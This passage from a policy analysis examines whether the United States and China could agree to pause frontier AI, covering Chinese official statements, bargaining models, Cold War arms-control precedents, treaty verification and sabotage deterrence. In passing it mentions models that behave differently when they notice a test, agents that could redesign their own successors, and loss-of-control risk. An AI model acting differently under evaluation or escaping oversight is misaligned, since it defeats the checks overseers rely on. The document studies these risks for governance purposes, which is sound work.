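The state's chip spending fits either aim. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). China would need chips both to train frontier models and to put AI in every factory, and American export controls give it a reason to make its own either way. A clearer sign of a race to superintelligence would be an effort to concentrate China's scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but Transformer found no concerted move of that kind. Beijing probably puts wide use first and wants to stay close enough to the frontier that nobody can shut it out.

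### What officials are afraid of

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about accidents, protests or spying. For example, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping's instruction to study and prevent AI's potential risks to protect the people's interests and national security. Xi gave that instruction to the Politburo in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so quoting it again is weak evidence that officials have become more worried.

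At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" (quoted in People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线*, 2026). Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that he also said AI must always remain under human control and that governments must promptly improve their safeguards against losing control, through laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters added that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling it.

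Chen Yixin published a list of six risks on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

| Risk | What Chen describes | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Unrest at home, encouraged from abroad |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos speed up the search for software weaknesses | Foreign capability |
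| Leaks | Foreign spies gather data with AI, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products | Foreign spies and careless users |
| Unequal development | Countries with a lead restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security | Foreign pressure |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms make decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and the law cannot keep up | Social instability |
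| Warfare | Better algorithms give an army control of the battlefield | Rival armies |

Most items on Chen's list involve foreign states or their agents, and loss of control has no heading of its own. Chen comes close to it in describing attacks and defences that run without people, but the concern there is what an enemy might do with such tools. A security ministry can be expected to focus on enemies, so the list is a better guide to that ministry's views than to those of the whole leadership.

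Castillo and Chan reported that Chen also called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) connects Chen's proposals to the national security reforms in China's new five-year plan. This makes Chen's article look more like part of a planned programme than a sudden reaction to events in California.

Another part of the state has given more weight to loss of control. The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, released a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance rather than law. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the framework covers autonomous agents and robots and lists "loss of control" as a core risk.

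China's binding rules deal mostly with threats to public order rather than dangers from the AI itself. A company must pass a government security review and register before it offers an AI service to the public. This gives Beijing a routine way to block a release, whereas Washington had to improvise one for Anthropic's Fable 5. The 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", but they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a far more dangerous model for its own use without this approval.

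The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 also would not restrict AI development inside China. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would restrict companies from deploying listed models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

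China's commerce ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. The Chinese controls would also keep some of the country's advances from rivals and give Beijing something to trade for relief from American controls. The lenient treatment of open-source models suggests that Beijing still wants Chinese AI to spread.

Chinese leaders seem sincerely worried about social instability, foreign pressure and loss of control over AI, but they respond to each differently. They legislate against instability, use trade policy against foreign pressure, and have responded to loss of control mainly with speeches and guidance. A government that expects ordinary regulation to contain a danger has little reason to pause AI development because of it.

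### Beijing's answer to the slowdown call

When reporters asked about Amodei's essay, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Because Guo did not separate the essay's call for a slowdown from its call for tighter chip controls, the reply is good evidence that Beijing rejects the two together but weak evidence that it would reject a slowdown alone.

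An editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's claim that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The editorial thus uses Amodei's own fear to argue against his remedy. Its claim is plausible for safety research, because developers who cannot compare results may repeat each other's mistakes. It is less convincing for chips, since more computing power would also help Chinese laboratories build dangerous systems sooner.

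Chinese commentators focused on the terms. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, told *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while hoping to "widen America's lead significantly". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, thought that those in the lead call for everyone to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, and predicted that no company would actually slow down. *Global Times* had already condemned the essay, so it was unlikely to quote many experts who liked it. But Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, made a similar point to AFP, saying that China fears "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology. Sun still thought that both countries were coming to a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

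This objection would hold even if Amodei had no ulterior motive, because the chip controls would keep widening the American lead in computing power during a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to computing power.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published in June, raises three practical objections to Anthropic's earlier proposal. First, companies could claim to have slowed down while secretly training new models in private data centres. Second, models change every few weeks or months, so several generations would pass while diplomats negotiated. Third, thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, too many for any agreement to cover. The third objection is weaker than it seems, because few of those groups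 have enough chips to reach the frontier. The second is a serious problem for a treaty that lists forbidden capabilities, but less so for one that limits computing power.

The Fudan researchers were also suspicious of the timing. Three days before it published its report, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and five days after the report it released Fable 5. The researchers noted that the company's two limits on military use mainly protect Americans, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a company that does such work is a neutral judge of who should slow down.

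The researchers wrote that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", presumably including their own. They also doubted that companies could solve a global safety problem without states to enforce the solution. Because they see a role for states in enforcement, their analysis leaves more room for a treaty between governments than its tone suggests.

### The follower's bargaining problem

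A pause would stop the United States from pulling further ahead of China, but it would keep China in second place. How Beijing weighs the two depends on how it expects the race to go, and Washington may expect a different outcome.

Suppose again that American capability is 10, Chinese capability is 8, and a race would take the United States to 14. For simplicity, let ψ, the weight each government puts on its rival's capability, be 1. Suppose also that a deal would stop the United States at 10 and let China advance to an agreed cap. A cap of 8 would freeze both countries at their current levels, and a cap of 10 would let China catch up.

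China accepts any cap that leaves it no worse off than racing would. If it expects a race to take it to 14 and sees no shared danger, it expects to finish level, so it insists on a cap of at least 10. Each point of expected loss from a catastrophe lowers that minimum by one. For the United States, each such point raises the highest cap it can accept by one.

| Where each side expects China to finish a race | Expected loss each side sees | Lowest cap China accepts | Highest cap the US accepts | Possible deal |
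|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | None, unless China gives up capability it has |
| Both expect 14 | 0 | 10 | 10 | China draws level |
| China expects 14, the US expects 12 | 0 | 10 | 8 | None |
| China expects 14, the US expects 12 | 1 | 9 | 9 | A cap of exactly 9 |
| China expects 14, the US expects 12 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Any cap from 8 to 10 |

In the first row, China would accept a plain freeze, but the United States would refuse because it expects to widen its lead. In the third row, each side is optimistic about its own prospects, and no terms satisfy both. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the losses the two governments fear add up to at least the size of their disagreement about where China would finish.

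That disagreement could easily be large. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index's finding that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent. A Chinese official could conclude from this that parity is close, while an American official could conclude from the gap in computing power that China will soon fall behind. If both are confident, a plain freeze would disappoint both.

Beijing might care more about its own growth than about its gap with the United States, as its AI+ initiative suggests. In that case ψ, the weight China puts on the gap relative to its own growth, is below 1, and China needs a higher cap on AI development.

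China might find a pause more attractive if the terms favored it. Under a ban on superintelligence, both countries could keep improving their models until they neared the forbidden level, which would give China time to catch up. The United States could also let China buy more chips. Either concession would shrink the US lead, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of accepting that.

Salib would instead have Washington threaten to throttle China's AI progress if it refuses a mutual deal. If the threat were credible and throttling would hold China to 12 instead of 14, the lowest cap it could accept, assuming no shared danger, would fall from 10 to 8, which is a plain freeze. But refusing would leave China worse off than if nobody had approached it, so the resulting pause would hardly be voluntary. The threat would also confirm what the *Global Times* says about American motives. The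 Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might even act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise consider if it believed that American companies using Taiwanese chips were close to AGI.

### How Beijing probably ranks the four outcomes

For a plain freeze with the chip controls still in place, the likeliest Chinese ranking in late 2026 is as follows.

| Rank | Outcome | Main evidence | Confidence |
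|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China races and the United States holds back | The official goal, set in 2017, of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Moderate |
| 2 | Both race | Hostility to the September proposal; belief that regulation can manage the danger | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Both hold back | Fear that a slowdown would make second place permanent | Low to moderate |
| 4 | China holds back and the United States races | Fear of American technological dominance and of American cyber capabilities | High |

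This ranking is a Deadlock, like the one inferred for Washington, but for a different reason. The Trump administration seems to want the gains from racing, whereas Beijing's stated objection is to the terms of the pause. If a pause let China catch up, Beijing might well prefer it to a mutual race, and China would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. If Xi fears losing control of AI as much as some lines of the July speech suggest, a pause on fair terms might even be Beijing's first choice, which would make the situation a trust dilemma.

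The evidence does not show which of these is right, because it consists of speeches, state media, one minister's article and comments by scholars who know that officials read what they say. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that China's worries about AI safety are similar to America's but do not "go viral in public". The lack of open alarm in Beijing is therefore weak evidence of what leaders discuss in private.

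Chinese officials may not have a settled view. According to the mid-2025 Cairo Review essay, they knew the argument that AGI would bring a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest that Beijing's refusal reflects its rivalry with Washington and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

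## Whether a pause can hold without an enforcer

If Washington and Beijing came to prefer a shared pause to a race, no court or police force could make either of them keep it. Governments and scientists have held back dangerous technologies without an enforcer before, with mixed results. Four Cold War cases can be compared by what people gave up, who shared the danger, whether anyone could detect cheating, and how fast others could respond to it.

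### Four choices from the Cold War

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the American government had to decide whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. That October, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build one. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in promising not to build one. They thought the promise could work without inspectors because any country that built the weapon would have to test it, foreign instruments would probably detect the test, and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

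President Truman never made the offer. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, he asked three senior advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He was probably right that the Soviet Union would not have stopped. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design its bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Even so, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in a 1976 book that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up. Both countries were in danger from nuclear war, but that danger depended on using the bomb, not building it, so fear of war did little to discourage building.

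Nuclear testing was different because the tests did harm. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout was appearing in milk and in children's teeth around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing, and the United States and Britain agreed to stop after finishing theirs. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, even without a treaty. They gave up new warhead designs but kept their arsenals. Each could detect the others' tests in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake, and the negotiators never agreed on how many inspections a permanent ban would need.

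The moratorium was already weak when it collapsed. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. In little more than two months it set off over 50 explosions, including the largest in history, in a series it had secretly prepared during the moratorium. The United States took two weeks to respond with an underground test, but it did not begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The treaty he signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments, but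 allowed tests underground.

Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research. It lost little by doing so, because germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own troops, and add almost nothing to the power of a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States was therefore better off ending its program, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

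The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned biological weapons for all its members but included no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its own programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but they got their first inside account only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian government admitted the programme in 1992. Even then, the United States did not resume making biological weapons, because its restraint had never depended on Soviet restraint.

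Scientists organised the last of these halts themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours. An escaped microbe might have infected the people in the laboratory first. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but there is no known case of anyone breaking the halt. Few groups could do the work, they mostly knew one another, and scientists had little to gain from a forbidden result they could not publish. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

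That halt lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and came before there was a biotechnology industry to lose money from it. It also did nothing to restrain military research. In the same period, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons organization, partly to exploit the new genetics.

### What carries over to AI

Restraint held where those who stopped gave up little. Nixon still had nuclear weapons, and Berg's colleagues had plenty of other experiments to do. Frontier AI is much more like the hydrogen bomb, because Washington and Beijing both expect it to add greatly to their power. It also promises economic growth, which the bomb did not. The biological precedents suggest starting with narrow limits on high-risk work that has little benefit. For example, a laboratory might agree not to let AI agents redesign their own successors unless people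 check each step. But AI companies value automated research for its speed, and these checks would slow it, so even this limit would require them to give up more than biologists did in the 1974 halt.

Like fallout and escaped microbes, AI could harm whoever creates it. But governments could measure fallout, and parents could understand what it meant to find it in their children's teeth. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance of losing control of a future AI system. A serious accident might provide one, as the Hugging Face incident began to do, but if governments wait for a clear accident, it may be one they can't recover from.

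It is less clear whether cheating on AI would be easy to detect, like a nuclear test, or easy to hide, like a germ laboratory. A training run sends out no seismic waves for foreign instruments to pick up, and the same computers can serve a bank or a secret weapons project. Biopreparat similarly hid behind vaccine work, but it never needed a building that used as much electricity as a city. As long as frontier AI needs very large data centres, outsiders can at least find out where training could be happening.

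The comparison with nuclear testing is most discouraging on speed of response. In 1961 the United States fell more than seven months behind in atmospheric testing, but this hardly mattered because its existing weapons still deterred an attack. Seven months could be America's entire lead in AI models, so a state that pauses would want to keep its chips, staff and plans ready in case a rival cheated and it had to resume quickly. The rival would see those preparations and worry, with reason, because readiness allowed the Soviet Union to test so much so soon.

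### What inspectors could see

The most detailed plan for stopping frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. States would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size, although people could keep using R1.

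The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is so low because a larger hidden group could reach the treaty's computing thresholds quickly. By a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 hidden chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. With 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, reaching the upper threshold would take a week. A dangerous model would probably need far more computing power than the upper threshold, but Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much it would need.

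To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, and spying. They could also inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Inspectors would then have to work out whether a data centre's chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips will later do much of this checking.

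None of this would reveal a better algorithm. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually ordinary home computers might be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at that rate.

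The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Research is easy to hide, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned kind. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse powers to track researchers, but they think superintelligence would concentrate power even more dangerously.

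AI progress has already weakened one part of the plan. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because merely running a model with that ability is dangerous. In late 2026, models were doing a growing share of that work inside the leading companies. An agreement made now would have to control how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive than limiting training.

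The table separates what governments or researchers can do now from what would need new agreements or equipment.

| What inspectors would check | How they would check it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Possible now |
| Where new advanced chips go | Factory and sales records, export licences | Partly in place for export controls, despite smuggling |
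| Where existing chips are | Declarations, intelligence, short-notice inspections | Proposed |
| Whether chips are training or running models | Inspectors on site, later features in the chips | Proposed; the technology is immature |
| What models a company uses in-house | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | A few companies have promised it; no treaty requires it |
| Whether researchers have found better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Spying only |

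A 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Martin School, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, examines a range of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and about trust between states. It still finds ways to check some important rules on AI development and use without exposing every secret in a data centre, but many would need substantial research and new equipment first. Governments that wanted to be able to pause in two years would have to start paying for that work now, before they had decided whether to pause.

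A cruder agreement could start sooner. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The essay borrows its method of checking compliance from nuclear safeguards, in which states declare their sites, inspectors account for the material, and teams can visit at short notice. The largest data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat.

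A cap on new construction would still let owners train whatever they liked in existing data centres, so it would slow frontier development without pausing it. It would also weaken as chips improved, because each new generation does more computing with the same electricity. China, which starts with far less computing power, would probably insist on a higher cap. But an agreement that inspectors could check from the outset might be worth more than a stricter one they couldn't, as negotiators decided when they left underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban.

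Tracking new chips, one proposed way to check a pause, is getting harder. It depends on a handful of companies making nearly all of the chips, and China is trying to build its own supply chain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that Washington now lets them buy. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chips are many years behind. If they improve, though, inspectors would need access to factories inside China and could learn much less from records in Taiwan. Export controls meant to preserve the American lead may therefore make a later pause harder to check.

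### Four ways to make restraint hold

Even perfect inspection would only tell each side what the other was doing. Each side would also need a reason to keep the agreement.

States could restrain themselves in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last step before taking another. Kennedy did this in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The three nuclear powers signed a test ban treaty within two months. Small steps reduce the reward for cheating. In an invented example, a year of secret racing against a rival that has paused is worth 24 points, and each month of mutual pause is worth 3 points to each side. If the two sides check on each other only at the end of the year, a cheater gains all 24 points before anyone responds. If they check every month, a cheater gains 2 points and then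 loses the remaining 11 months of mutual pause, worth 33 points.

The example assumes that a cheat's advantage grows evenly. If a single month of secret work might produce AI that rapidly improved itself, monthly checks would be too slow. Small steps therefore suit the early stages of restraint, when each side risks little. The two governments could begin by declaring their largest data centres, then announce large training runs in advance, and only later agree to limit those runs. Scher and colleagues also recommend building up to their treaty in stages, because they accept that neither government yet wants the full treaty.

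A treaty could instead set out penalties that states accept in advance. MIRI's draft starts with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then lets states disrupt a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. These penalties would work better against small countries than against the two that matter most, the United States and China. Both would be first members of the council that runs the agreement, and nobody else could force either of them to comply. If China broke the treaty, the main penalty would be whatever the United States chose to impose, as it would be without a treaty. Between the two great powers, a binding pause might therefore work much like a reciprocal one.

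The United States and China could partly make up for the lack of an enforcer by agreeing on automatic penalties. China depends on American chip technology, and the United States depends on Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Under a treaty, a state that turned away inspectors could lose those supplies for a year. But both governments already restrict these exports in trade disputes, and a country already under sanctions has less to fear from more of them.

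Sharing technology can reward restraint instead of penalizing its absence. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which new technologies may harm everyone and the first to reach a powerful form of AI gains a large advantage. In the bargain they study, the follower gives up the most dangerous work, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have, though alliances and other pressures are also part of the reason.

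Stafford and Trager explain why a leader who pays the follower to stop racing tends to fail. If the leader makes one large payment, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be too far ahead for the follower to catch up, and will then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the follower refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge instead avoids the problem, because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can last even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

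Whether the leader and a follower can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. When both the final prize and the benefits of the advances along the way are large, a follower that is too far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal. The gap can sometimes also be too small, presumably because a follower that is nearly level would rather try to win. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Nobody can tell from these figures whether the gap suits a deal, because the theoretical model measures knowledge in units that have no counterpart in real research.

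A more practical obstacle is that China already gets much of what the United States could offer. Its companies use openly published research and copy American models without promising any restraint in return. American officials who regard this copying as theft are unlikely to propose giving the research away. They might find it easier to offer safety methods, which few people want to withhold, or computing power for medicine and science. Scher and colleagues suggest giving countries that join their treaty access to AI infrastructure.

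The last way to enforce restraint is to threaten anyone who breaks it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position because AI projects are so vulnerable. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

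This kind of deterrence has an advantage over a treaty, because it can work on a government that sees no danger in AI and would never sign one. But it is much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A country retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur would have to act before any harm had happened, on a guess about how close a rival was to superintelligence. It might act after the rival had already won, or so early that it started a war over an ordinary commercial system. Bombing a data centre would also leave the researchers alive, and perhaps several copies of the model intact. And the threat would encourage states to hide their projects or scatter them across many sites, which would remove much of the visibility that every other method depends on.

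States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before, but mostly those of weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided against it. Both countries now have nuclear weapons, so attacking either one's data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker.

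| Way of holding a pause | What a cheat stands to lose | Can a state refuse? | Can it leave freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reciprocal steps | The other side's restraint | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed penalties | Trade, money or technology | Yes | Only at the agreed price |
| Shared benefits | Further discoveries from the leader | Yes | Yes, but the sharing ends |
| Threat of sabotage | The AI project, and perhaps peace | Only by risking attack | No |

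A pause that a state keeps only because it fears sabotage is not voluntary, while the other three arrangements all begin with consent. The categories can overlap in practice. For example, states would join MIRI's draft treaty by consent, but the treaty would permit attacks on the projects of states that never joined.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of accidents, and keep people involved in military decisions, but they did not agree to pause or slow AI development.

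The talks began in May, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and decided to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal did not cover chip export controls. Leaving them out made the proposal easier to agree on, but it also meant the proposal lacked the concession China most wants.

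Trump lowered expectations further before the Washington summit that week. He said AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). This is some of the most direct evidence of whether the two governments prefer a mutual race or mutual restraint, although Trump was speaking for Xi as well as himself.

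On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The White House, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had said which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

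People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it has the same limits. A hotline helps two governments that both want to avoid an accident, but it cannot detect cheating because each side reports on itself. If an American company's agents attacked Chinese networks by mistake, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But a Chinese laboratory that secretly trained a model in violation of an agreement would have no reason to call.

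The channel could still help a later pause indirectly. Officials in one capital can achieve little if they are the only ones worried, and regular reports of serious incidents would give both governments the same evidence at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate over what each must disclose.

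Other experts at the same Brookings event in October expected little more than that for now. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without requiring either side to restrain itself, for instance by comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they notice a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable model because the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations need. This is a good objection to a treaty in 2026, but it is also a reason to hold the exchanges, which could produce some of that data.

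Bessent set out American hopes for the November round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expects the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Methods for testing finished models would help in a pause, because both sides would need a common way to tell when a system had become too dangerous. However, these methods would not reveal models that a company never releases.

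Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that both otherwise kept to familiar positions, with Trump warning against regulation and Xi calling for human control. Without a definition, the guardrails do not limit either country, and neither leader offered to give up any capability.

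The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions. In one version he gave, the agreement covered "any military decisions", but in another it covered only major military operations, which would leave room for a drone that picks its own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

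This promise is more like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons than like a pause. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, so each has good reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does. Compliance is very hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved the software's recommendation. That may not matter much while both sides want to comply. But if AI became so much faster than people that waiting for an officer meant losing a battle, each side would be tempted to remove the officer and to suspect the other of having done so. Most importantly, the promise limits how armies use AI, and both countries can keep it while developing more capable systems as fast as they like.

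Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they agreed there to declare large data centres or give notice of large training runs, it would be their first agreement that could help either side check whether the other was keeping to a pause.
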